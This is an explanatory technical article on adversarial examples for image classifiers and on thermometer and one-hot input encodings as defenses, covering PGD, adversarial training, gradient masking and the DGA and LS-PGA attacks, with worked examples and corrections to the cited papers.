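# Thermometer encoding and input discretization as defenses against adversarial examples

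## Adversarial perturbations, gradient attacks and the idea of discretizing the input

Input discretization is a defense for image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets them wrong. Before the classifier processes an image, a fixed preprocessing step replaces each pixel value, normally one of 256 shades, with one of a much smaller set of codes. Researchers took up the idea around 2017 and 2018. The simplest version rounds each value to one of a few allowed numbers. The best-known version, thermometer encoding, turns each value into a string of bits. Buckman, Roy and colleagues reported in *Thermometer Encoding*, presented at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), that it made networks much harder to fool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a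 False Sense of Security* with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), an attack that runs the true model forward and uses a smooth substitute when computing gradients.

### Small changes within a budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimizer to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded on every network and every sample they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label assorted photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still 51% accurate after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made the images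 hardly readable, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Research on adversarial examples often uses three image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as dogs, frogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet contains over 14 million photographs in about 20,000 categories, though experiments on adversarial examples usually use about 1,000 of these categories.

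The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the most by which an attacker may change any one pixel value. In mathematical terms it limits the maximum norm of the perturbation δ:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Under this rule, the attacker may alter every pixel of the image at once, as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017, *Feature Squeezing*). Papers quote this limit, called the budget, on two scales, which often causes confusion. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 8 when they run from 0 to 255.

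The usual budget for MNIST is 0.3, or about 76 on the 0–255 scale, which is a visible change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defends large MNIST budgets because each pixel records roughly "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the digit. However, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) observes that with a budget above 0.5, an attacker could turn every image the same uniform gray, and no classifier could then tell the digits apart.

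### Why many tiny changes add up

How can a change of 8 shades out of 255 overturn a confident prediction? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with an argument about linear models. Take a classifier that computes one score, $s = w^\top x + b$, and predicts one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Here $x$ is the list of $n$ pixel values, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. A perturbation δ changes the score by

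$$w^\top \delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i$$

The attacker chooses each $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. Pixel $i$ therefore contributes at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and it contributes exactly that much when $\delta_i$ has the full size ε and the same sign as $w_i$. Adding up the pixels gives the worst case:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^\top \delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

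where $m$ is the average absolute weight. For a given $m$, the shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though the budget for each one stays the same. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker flips all the signs.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.05 and the budget is 0.031. One pixel value can then move the score by about 0.0016, which is next to nothing. All of them together can move it by 0.031 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. If the model is logistic regression, which converts the score to a probability, a score of 2 means 88% confidence in the right class. After the attack the score is about −2.8 and the confidence about 6%. (Pixels already close to 0 or 1 leave the attacker a little less room.)

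The same arithmetic shows why random noise is so weak. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, most of the contributions to the score cancel. With all weights of size 0.05, the score typically shifts by only about 0.09, some 55 times less than in the worst case. Both perturbations change every pixel by ε, and the worst case is larger only because it uses the signs of the weights to choose each pixel's direction.

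For linear models this argument is a proof, and the experiments are consistent with it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed in this way with a budget of 0.25.

They also hypothesized that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason. They argued that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train, so a network's response to a small change should be nearly linear too. Attacks based on this idea work very well, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test that contradicted the hypothesis. A piecewise linear network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each, and the hypothesis predicts that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same region. In the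 test, they lay in different regions, and the path towards the adversarial image crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The argument is a sound account of how small changes can accumulate, but it is doubtful as a full explanation of why real networks fail. This matters for thermometer encoding, whose purpose was to break the linearity.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

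In a deep network there is no single list of weights whose signs an attacker could copy. The gradient takes its place. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that is large when a network with parameters θ does badly on image $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the linear argument, moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

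$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

For a linear score this is the exact worst case. For a curved loss one large step may overshoot, so Mądry and colleagues used many small ones. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point within the budget and repeats this step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

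At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image $x^t$, keeps only the signs, and moves each pixel by a small amount α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. In their CIFAR-10 setting, ε is 8, α is 2 and the attack takes seven steps. A pixel that starts at 100 must therefore stay between 92 and 108. Seven upward steps would take it to 114, but the projection keeps it at 108.

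Each run of PGD may end at a different image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. The conjecture depends on the gradients carrying information about where the loss is high.

PGD also provides a way to train. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against it during training, and Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

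$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big)$$

The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, finding the perturbation that increases the loss most, and the trainer's is the outer minimum, choosing parameters that keep the average loss low under such perturbations. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, updates the parameters on the perturbed images instead of the originals, and repeats. PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, and the theorem that would justify the procedure assumes a smoother loss than real networks have. In their experiments, the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

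The quality of the inner attack matters a great deal. In experiments with large budgets, a network trained with FGSM learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but showed no robustness against PGD. A network trained against a weak attack may therefore learn to resist only that attack.

### What an accuracy under attack means

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines the ideal version as the probability that the prediction is correct for every image within the budget around a test image. Experiments can't measure this probability directly because there are far too many such images to try. Instead, they run a particular attack and measure the share of test images still classified correctly. That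 share is an upper bound on the ideal robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may lower it.

The choice of attack can change a network's measured robustness considerably. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. With the same perturbation budget for each attack, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

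Those were white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole model, including its preprocessing. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on another model and applies them to the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that this works. Digits perturbed by an average distortion of 0.065 to fool one small network also fooled a smaller network 20.3% of the time, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 never did. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks trained on separate sets of images.

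Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. Seven-step PGD reduced that same CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50.0% when computed on the network itself, but only to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy. The attack had almost no effect when computed on a copy trained only on clean images (86.0% accuracy). Transfer attacks are useful here because they require no gradient from the target.

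### Step functions and the missing gradient

Rounding is the simplest discretization. Chen and colleagues write it, for pixel values between 0 and 1 and $k$ allowed values, as

$$T(x_i) = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x_i + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1}$$

where the brackets $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ mean rounding down to a whole number. With $k = 8$, the allowed values are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The graph of this function is a staircase. On each step the output is constant, so the derivative is exactly zero. At the edge of a step the output jumps and has no derivative.

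Now put this staircase in front of a network and run PGD. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to an original pixel is the gradient with respect to the rounded pixel multiplied by the slope of the staircase:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial T(x_i)} \cdot T'(x_i)$$

The derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero too, however sensitive the network is to the rounded value. PGD uses the sign of this gradient, which is also zero, so each step leaves the image unchanged. An attack that starts at a random point within the budget ends there, and so adds only random noise, which classifiers tolerate rather well. Anyone judging by the accuracy under this attack would conclude that the defense was excellent.

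Discretization obstructs gradient attacks because the function is flat, not because it has sharp corners. Ordinary networks are full of rectifiers, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A rectifier has no derivative at its corner, but this causes little difficulty for PGD. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (2013) makes the same distinction in another setting. Its method for passing gradients backwards works with functions like the rectifier but fails with a hard threshold, which is flat everywhere except at its jump.

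### Losing the gradient and losing the perturbation

Researchers hoped that discretizing the input would help in two distinct ways. It would deprive the attacker of the gradient, and it would remove the perturbation itself, because preprocessing would round a slightly changed pixel to the same value as the original.

A zero gradient after discretization means only that an infinitely small change to a pixel has no effect. The attack budget allows larger changes, and some of these move a pixel from one discrete level to the next. Images within the budget may therefore still fool the classifier, even though the gradient no longer helps the attacker find them. This is called gradient masking, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as preventing a model from revealing meaningful gradients. An attacker who suspects gradient masking can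 use a method that Goodfellow (2017) described in slides that also presented thermometer encoding. The attacker trains a differentiable substitute for a target that may not be differentiable, attacks the substitute, and transfers the result to the target.

Rounding protects the classifier completely if every image within the attacker's budget produces the same codes as the original, because the classifier then receives exactly the same input and must give the same answer. Whether this happens depends on where the pixels lie, since rounding removes some changes and enlarges others. With eight allowed values, a pixel at 0.43 rounds to 3/7, as does every value within 0.031 of it, so the attacker's change disappears. A pixel at 0.49 also rounds to 3/7, but if the attacker raises it to 0.521, it rounds to 4/7. The network then receives a change of 0.143, more than four times as large as the one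 the attacker made.

Xu and colleagues argued that the set of possible images is much larger than recognition requires, and that rounding leaves an adversary fewer images to choose from by merging many into one. They used rounding mainly as a detector, comparing a network's prediction on the original image with its predictions on simplified versions and treating a large disagreement as a sign of tampering. Combined with a smoothing filter, this caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false alarms on about 5% of legitimate images. Those attacks targeted the plain network, without knowledge of the defense. The result is good evidence that rounding and smoothing disturb perturbations designed for an undefended network, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who knows where the rounding steps are and aims for their edges. Xu and colleagues left robustness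 against such an attacker for further work.

Buckman and colleagues also wanted the model to respond less linearly to its input, which rounding alone cannot achieve. A rounded pixel is still a single number that the first layer multiplies by a single weight, so raising it from 1/7 to 2/7 has the same effect on a linear score as raising it from 5/7 to 6/7. To let the network respond differently at different brightnesses, preprocessing must give it several inputs per pixel, each with its own weight.

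## One-hot and thermometer codes for pixel values

One-hot and thermometer codes both begin by sorting a pixel value into one of $k$ levels, the intervals that together cover the range from 0 to 1. Buckman and colleagues made the levels equally wide. With ten of them, the first runs from 0 to 0.1, the second from just above 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. (On MNIST they also tried placing the boundaries at percentiles of the pixel values, which changed neither accuracy nor robustness significantly.) With equal widths, the level of a pixel value $x$ is

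$$q(x) = \min\{\, j \in \{1,\dots,k\} : x \le j/k \,\}$$

The one-hot code is a vector of $k$ bits in which only the bit of the pixel's level is 1:

$$\chi(x)_m = \begin{cases} 1 & m = q(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The thermometer code sets that bit and every bit after it to 1:

$$\tau(x)_m = \begin{cases} 1 & m \ge q(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each thermometer bit is the sum of the one-hot bits up to and including its own position. In other words, the thermometer code is the cumulative sum of the one-hot code. Buckman and colleagues illustrate the codes with three pixel values and ten levels:

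| Pixel value | Level | Rounded to a number | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2 | 0.15 | 0100000000 | 0111111111 |
| 0.66 | 7 | 0.65 | 0000001000 | 0000001111 |
| 0.92 | 10 | 0.95 | 0000000001 | 0000000001 |

Their formal definition mistakenly uses the *largest* $j$ for which $x \le j/k$. Since no pixel value exceeds 1, that $j$ is always $k$, and every pixel would get the same code. Their examples are correct only if $j$ is the smallest such value, as in the formula above.

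Athalye and colleagues define the thermometer bits differently. Their bit $m$ is 1 when $x > m/k$, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000 instead of 0000001111. This is the complement of the other code, with every 0 and 1 exchanged, rather than the same code written backwards. The choice makes no real difference to a network, which can compensate by flipping the signs of its first-layer weights and adjusting a constant. *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (2022) compares the bits to marks on a thermometer that the mercury passes one by one as the value rises. That comparison fits the version of Athalye and colleagues, where brighter pixels have more ones. From here on, "thermometer code" means the version of Buckman and colleagues, where brighter pixels have fewer ones.

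The last bit is redundant in either version, because it is 1 for every pixel in the table and would always be 0 in the complement. An $n$-bit thermometer code therefore has only $n-1$ informative bits, as *CRISP* (2026) notes for its own encoding. Some constructions drop the constant bit. For example, *Beyond the Hamming Cliff* (2026), a comparison of binary codes, uses 255 bits for 256 values.

### What the first layer computes

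Consider one unit in the network's first layer and one pixel value $x$. The unit has $k$ weights for this pixel's code, $w_1$ to $w_k$, and it adds the pixel's contribution $s(x)$ to those of the other pixels. With a one-hot code, all but one of the products are zero:

$$s(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m \chi(x)_m = w_{q(x)}$$

The unit simply looks up the weight for the pixel's level. Buckman and colleagues compare this to the way a language model looks up a word's list of numbers in a table. With a thermometer code, the unit adds up a run of weights:

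$$s(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{k} w_m \tau(x)_m = \sum_{m=q(x)}^{k} w_m$$

For the value 0.66 in the table, the one-hot contribution is $w_7$ and the thermometer contribution is $w_7 + w_8 + w_9 + w_{10}$.

In both cases the contribution is constant within a level and may change at each boundary, so its graph is a staircase with $k$ steps. Both codes can produce any such staircase. Suppose the desired heights are $a_1, \dots, a_k$. With a one-hot code, the weights are the heights themselves, $w_j = a_j$. With a thermometer code, they are the differences between neighboring heights:

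$$w_k = a_k, \qquad w_j = a_j - a_{j+1} \quad \text{for } j < k$$

Suppose there are four levels and the unit should respond only to level 3, so the heights are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The one-hot weights equal the heights. The thermometer weights are 0, −1, 1 and 0, and adding them up from each level through the last gives the heights. This conversion works for every unit and every pixel, so two networks of the same shape can compute exactly the same functions whichever code each uses, and any difference in their performance must come from training.

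A rounded pixel has a single weight, so the response changes by the same amount from each level to the next. With a one-hot or thermometer code, training can set each of these changes separately, so the response can be flat across dark values, for example, and steep across bright ones.

This freedom is relevant to the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many tiny contributions add up to a large shift. Contributions still add up across pixels, but encoding changes how much each pixel can contribute. With 16 levels, each level is 0.0625 wide, so an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.031 can push it across at most one boundary. Under a thermometer code, crossing the boundary between levels $j$ and $j+1$ flips one bit and changes the sum by exactly $|w_j|$. The attacker gains nothing from a pixel with no boundary within reach, but may gain a great deal from one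 near a boundary where $|w_j|$ is large. The encoding therefore helps only if training keeps $|w_j|$ small at boundaries near common pixel values.

A thermometer code is also equivalent to an extra network layer. *Spartan Networks* (2018) points out that a unit with a step activation, which outputs 1 when its input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, computes one thermometer bit. Several such units with increasing thresholds compute the whole code. The paper proposes learning the thresholds instead of fixing them in advance.

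### Why order matters

A one-hot code discards the order of the levels. Any two different one-hot codes differ in exactly two bits and are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, whether the pixels are neighboring grays or black and white. Two thermometer codes differ in one bit for each level that separates them. In the table, the codes for 0.66 and 0.92 differ in three bits, and those for 0.13 and 0.92 differ in eight.

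Buckman and colleagues say that pixels closer in value always get closer thermometer codes if their levels differ. This is true of the levels but not always of the original values. With ten levels, 0.19 is closer to 0.31 than to 0.05, but its code differs from 0.31's in two bits and from 0.05's in only one, because of where the level boundaries fall.

Codes more compact than the thermometer code preserve the order of pixel values less well. In ordinary 8-bit binary, the neighboring values 127 and 128 differ in all eight bits. A Gray code fixes this by changing exactly one bit at each step, but *Beyond the Hamming Cliff* notes that values far apart may also differ in only one bit. The thermometer code avoids both problems but needs more bits, about one per level.

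Encoding the order of the levels changes which weights each pixel updates during training. Suppose a pixel is in level 7 of 10, and gradient descent lowers the weights of its active bits by a small amount $c$. With a one-hot code, only $w_7$ changes, so only the height of level 7 falls. With a thermometer code, the weights $w_7$ to $w_{10}$ all fall by $c$, so the heights of levels 1 to 7 fall by $4c$, level 8 by $3c$, level 9 by $2c$ and level 10 by $c$. What the network learns from one shade therefore carries over to others, including shades that are rare in the training images.

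Weight decay, which Buckman and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, gives a further reason to expect a difference. It penalizes the sum of the squared weights. With a one-hot code, these are the squared heights of the staircase. With a thermometer code, all but the last are squared differences between neighboring heights. An attacker exploits these differences by pushing a pixel across a boundary, so weight decay with a thermometer code mildly favors the low steps that limit such an attack.

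Buckman and colleagues reported that thermometer codes did better than one-hot codes in most settings, which fits this account, although the attack by Athalye and colleagues later undermined the accuracy figures behind the comparison. The argument about order is still used even though the defense failed. *Differentiable Logic Gate Networks for Low-Latency EEG Classification on Edge Devices* (2026) uses thermometer codes for brain recordings because one-hot codes would treat the signal levels as unrelated.

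### Encoding without losing information

Buckman and colleagues use "quantization" to mean replacing a number with a coarser number, and "discretization" to mean replacing it with a vector of bits. Input discretization in the broader sense includes both. They drew the distinction because a code can change the form of the input without removing any information.

An 8-bit image has 256 possible shades, $v/255$ for $v$ from 0 to 255. With $k = 256$, the level function puts shade $v$ in level $v+1$, so each shade has its own level and the original image can be recovered from the codes. Rounding to 256 numbers would also leave the image essentially unchanged, but encoding it at 256 levels gives the first layer 256 weights per pixel value instead of one.

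Encoding might help by removing small perturbations or by changing the function that the network learns. Using 256 levels separates these explanations, because a change of 8 shades then moves a pixel by 8 levels and the code removes none of the perturbation. Any real gain in robustness would have to come from the learned function, though an apparent gain might come from the missing gradient. At 16 levels, each level covers 16 shades, so some perturbations leave the pixel in the same level and disappear. Buckman and colleagues used 16 levels in most of their experiments, where all of these effects can occur together.

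### The precedent in PixelRNN

Goodfellow and colleagues had found that networks with more strongly nonlinear activation functions resisted adversarial examples better but were hard to train and made more mistakes on clean images. Buckman and colleagues therefore put the nonlinearity into the preprocessing and left the rest of the network unchanged. They needed a code that a network could learn well from, and they cited PixelRNN, a network that generates images one pixel at a time, as evidence that one-hot codes for 256 color values work well as inputs.

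The precedent is weaker than that suggests. Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, only scaled and centered the input images. They used the 256 categories in the network's output, which gave a probability for each possible value of the next color. This worked better than predicting a continuous distribution, with one version of the model needing 3.06 bits instead of 3.22 to describe each color value on CIFAR-10. The experiment shows that networks can handle pixel values as separate categories, but it did not test one-hot inputs.

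It also offers some evidence that a network can work without a built-in order of values. Van den Oord and colleagues did not build into the model the fact that values such as 51 and 52 are neighbors, yet it learned to predict sensible distributions over the 256 values. A network with one-hot inputs may likewise learn from data the order of levels that a thermometer code provides from the start.

### Tensor shape and the cost in parameters

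*Increasing Security of Neural Networks by Discretizing Neural Network Inputs* (Roy, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2022), a Google patent on the method, describes how the encoding changes the shape of the input. A color image of height $H$ and width $W$ is an array of $H \times W \times 3$ numbers. With three levels, it becomes $H \times W \times 9$, with three channels each for red, green and blue. With $k$ levels, $c$ color channels become $ck$ channels. A CIFAR-10 image encoded at 16 levels grows from 32 × 32 × 3 to 32 × 32 × 48, or from 3,072 numbers to 49,152 bits. The encoding step has no trainable parameters.

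The same expansion is useful for networks that accept only binary inputs. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026), which studies image classifiers built from logic gates, uses 31 thresholds for each of the three color channels in CIFAR-10, giving 93 binary channels.

Only the first layer of the network has to grow. If it is a convolutional layer with filters of width $C_w$ and height $C_h$ and with $C_o$ output channels, it has $C_w C_h C_o c$ weights on an ordinary image and $k$ times as many on an encoded one. The number of extra weights is

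$$C_w \cdot C_h \cdot C_o \cdot c \cdot (k-1)$$

For a layer with 3 × 3 filters and 16 output channels on color images, using 16 levels raises the number of weights from 432 to 6,912. This increase is small for a network with millions of weights. Buckman and colleagues report increases of 0.03% of all parameters on MNIST, 0.08% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

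The SVHN figure, 2.3%, is about 29 times the CIFAR-10 figure, even though both networks took color images and had the same width factor. The SVHN network was half as deep, but that can hardly explain such a large gap, so either the first layers differed or one of the percentages is wrong. Both percentages are still small, and Buckman and colleagues reasonably concluded that extra capacity was unlikely to explain their results.

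### Evidence that encoded networks are less linear

Buckman and colleagues claim in their abstract that thermometer encoding helps networks find "more-non-linear decision boundaries". They support this with plots but give no numerical measure of linearity.

Buckman and colleagues plotted what the first layer learned on MNIST after adversarial training with a budget of 0.3. They used learned weights to turn each code back into a single number and plotted that number against the original pixel value. An unencoded pixel gives a straight line, and a rounded one gives a staircase that follows the line. The encoded pixels gave a strongly nonlinear curve that was almost flat near 0 and near 1, the most common values in MNIST. Changing a black or white pixel by up to 0.3 therefore had hardly any effect on what the rest of the network received. The staircase derivation would predict this mechanism,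 with low steps where the pixel values lie. MNIST is an easy case, however, because rounding every pixel to black or white would also produce flat stretches at both ends.

Another plot shows the probability of each class along a straight line from a clean image to its adversarial counterpart and beyond. The curves were mostly piecewise linear for an ordinary network and jagged for a thermometer-encoded one. The jaggedness is weak evidence of robustness, because even a purely linear classifier would produce a jagged curve if its input were discretized first.

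They also plotted two-dimensional slices of image space, with the adversarial direction on one axis and a random perpendicular direction on the other. The boundaries between right and wrong answers were almost straight for ordinary networks and more curved for encoded ones. But curvature alone did not provide protection, since encoded MNIST networks trained only on clean images still had zero accuracy under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.3. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that the encoding was meant to break linearity but concluded that in practice it only deprived attackers of usable gradients.

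Buckman and colleagues reported a weakness in their method. They trained MNIST networks against attacks with a budget of 0.3, then attacked them with increasing budgets. The accuracy of the encoded networks held up well until the budget reached 0.3 and collapsed just beyond it, while networks with ordinary inputs kept some accuracy. Buckman and colleagues attributed the collapse to the same nonlinearity that had helped the networks resist the attacks used in training.

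The staircase suggests why. With 16 levels and a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to level 5 and lower a white pixel only to level 12. Training images almost never contain pixels in levels 6 to 11, except at the gray edges of pen strokes. With a one-hot code, the weights for those levels therefore stay close to their random starting values. With a thermometer code, every dark pixel adds all six weights together, so training constrains their sum but hardly constrains the individual weights. A budget of 0.32 is enough to reach level 6 from black and level 11 from white, where the network's response depends on weights that training has barely constrained.

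## Attacking a discrete code through a continuous relaxation

An ordinary gradient attack fails at the encoding step because a tiny change to a pixel leaves its code unchanged. But the loss still has a gradient with respect to the code, because the first layer multiplies the bits by weights as it would any other numbers. Backpropagation can therefore estimate how the loss would change if a bit rose from 0 to 0.01, even though no image produces such a bit. Buckman and colleagues used this gradient to build two white-box attacks, discrete gradient ascent (DGA) and logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which they needed for both testing and adversarial training.

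Both attacks begin with a mask, which limits each pixel to the levels that the budget lets it reach. For a pixel value $x$, the allowed levels are

$$A = \{\, q(x') : |x' - x| \le \varepsilon,\; 0 \le x' \le 1 \,\}$$

With ten levels and a budget of 0.1, a pixel at 0.66 can take any value from 0.56 to 0.76, so its allowed levels are 6, 7 and 8. In *Blind Pre-Processing*, Rakin, He and colleagues (2018) used LS-PGA to test their own defense. They computed the mask of allowed levels by discretizing $k+1$ values between the lowest and highest permitted ones. If those values are evenly spaced, neighbors are at most one level's width apart, so no allowed level is skipped.

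On CIFAR-10, with 16 levels and a budget of 0.031, the mask allows only one level for the nine darkest and nine brightest of the 256 shades, and exactly two for each of the others.

### Discrete gradient ascent

DGA starts by moving every pixel to a random allowed level. The attacker then computes the gradient at the encoded image and uses it to estimate the loss for each alternative. If $c$ is the pixel's current code, $c'$ another code and $g_m$ the gradient for bit $m$, the first-order estimate is

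$$L(c') \approx L(c) + \sum_{m=1}^{k} (c'_m - c_m)\, g_m$$

With a one-hot code, moving from level $a$ to level $l$ turns one bit off and another on, so the estimated change is $g_l - g_a$. With a thermometer code, each level has a run of active bits, and its score is the sum of their gradients:

$$S_l = \sum_{m=l}^{k} g_m$$

The estimated change is then $S_l - S_a$. Since $S_a$ is the same for every candidate, the attacker picks the allowed level with the highest score for each pixel, updates all pixels at the same time, and repeats the procedure from the new image.

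For the same pixel at 0.66, suppose the gradient is 0.5 for bit 6, −0.3 for bit 7, and 0.2 for bits 8 to 10 together.

| Allowed level | Thermometer code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0000011111 | 0.4 |
| 7 (original) | 0000001111 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 0000000111 | 0.2 |

Both neighboring levels look more harmful than the original level, and level 6 looks the most harmful, so DGA moves the pixel directly to level 6, whatever level it started at.

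The estimate has two weaknesses. It is accurate for very small changes, but flipping a bit changes it by 1, the largest change possible. It also treats each pixel as if all the others were going to stay where they are, when in fact they all jump together. A toy problem shows how badly this can go. Let two pixels have two allowed levels each, written as 0 and 1, and let the loss be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match:

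$$L(a,b) = a + b - 2ab$$

At $a = b = 0$ the gradient for each pixel is 1, so both jump to 1, where they match and the loss is still 0. The gradient for each is now −1, so both jump back. DGA can repeat this forever without reaching either of the points where the loss is 1.

The result of DGA also depends on the random start, so an attacker can run the attack several times and keep the image with the greatest loss.

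### The same estimate in HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same calculation to attack text classifiers. Text is already discrete, so the attacker has no underlying pixel value to adjust. A character-level classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, and replacing character $a$ with character $b$ changes the loss by an estimated $g_b - g_a$. This is the DGA score for a one-hot code, with characters in place of levels. One backward pass gives an estimate for every possible replacement at every position.

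The two attacks use the estimate under different limits. An image attacker may change every pixel slightly. A text attacker tries to change very few characters, because each change is visible. HotFlip therefore replaces one character at a time and can use beam search, which keeps several promising partial attacks and extends each of them. The attacker can recompute the gradient on the altered text after each replacement, so the estimates don't have to account for thousands of simultaneous changes. Changing one pixel at a time would have solved the toy problem above immediately.

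HotFlip also has a counterpart to the mask. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted the attack to whole words, they allowed only replacements with the same part of speech and a similar word vector in the model. This restriction is looser than a pixel budget, since swapping two words with similar vectors can still change what a sentence means.

### Logit-space projected gradient ascent

In LS-PGA, the attacker replaces the jumps between levels with small steps by letting a pixel be in several levels at once, in adjustable proportions. This is a relaxation, meaning that it extends a problem with separate choices to the continuous range between them.

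Each allowed level $l$ gets a logit $u_l$, an unrestricted number that determines its share of the mixture. The attacker draws the starting logits from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and sets the logits of all other levels to minus infinity. A softmax then turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$p_l = \frac{e^{u_l/T}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{u_j/T}}$$

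When the temperature $T$ is high, the levels inside the mask get nearly equal weights, and when it is low, almost all the weight goes to the one with the highest logit. Levels outside the mask always get a weight of exactly 0.

For a one-hot network, the weights themselves are the soft code. For a thermometer network, the attacker takes their cumulative sum:

$$\tilde\tau_m = \sum_{l \le m} p_l$$

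The network processes this soft code, and every operation from the logits to the loss is now differentiable. The attacker moves each logit by a fixed step ξ in the direction that raises the loss, updates the temperature, and repeats:

$$u_l \leftarrow u_l + \xi\, \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_l}\right)$$

After the last step, the attacker gives each pixel the hard code of the level with the highest logit. The attacker doesn't need to project the result onto the budget, because the mask has already excluded all levels outside the budget.

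Suppose the pixel at 0.66 starts with logits of −0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 for levels 6, 7 and 8. At a temperature of 1 the weights are 0.19, 0.56 and 0.25. The soft thermometer code has 0 in its first five places, then 0.19, 0.75 and three 1s. To find the direction of each step, the attacker needs the gradient for the logits, which for a thermometer code is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_l} = \frac{p_l}{T}\,(S_l - \bar S), \qquad \bar S = \sum_{j \in A} p_j S_j$$

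Here $S_l$ is the same score that DGA uses, but LS-PGA computes it at the soft image. A level's logit rises if its score is above the weighted average and falls if it is below. With the scores from the table, the average is about 0.07, so the logits of levels 6 and 8 rise and level 7's falls.

The sign of the gradient doesn't reflect that level 6 is twice as harmful as level 8, so both logits rise at the same speed. Level 8 stays 0.3 ahead of level 6 until the average score rises above level 8's score of 0.2. With a step of 1 and fixed scores, level 8 has the highest logit after one step and level 6 has the highest after two. With a step of 0.01, level 7 still has the highest logit after seven steps, at 0.83 against 0.17 for level 8, so the attack would leave the pixel at its original level.

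LS-PGA as defined here is not equivalent to DGA when each takes only one step, although Buckman and colleagues state that the two attacks are. In this example, DGA chooses level 6 immediately, while one step of LS-PGA leaves the pixel at level 7 or moves it to level 8, depending on the step size. The attacks would agree if the logits started equal and the attacker took one very large step along the full gradient instead of its sign.

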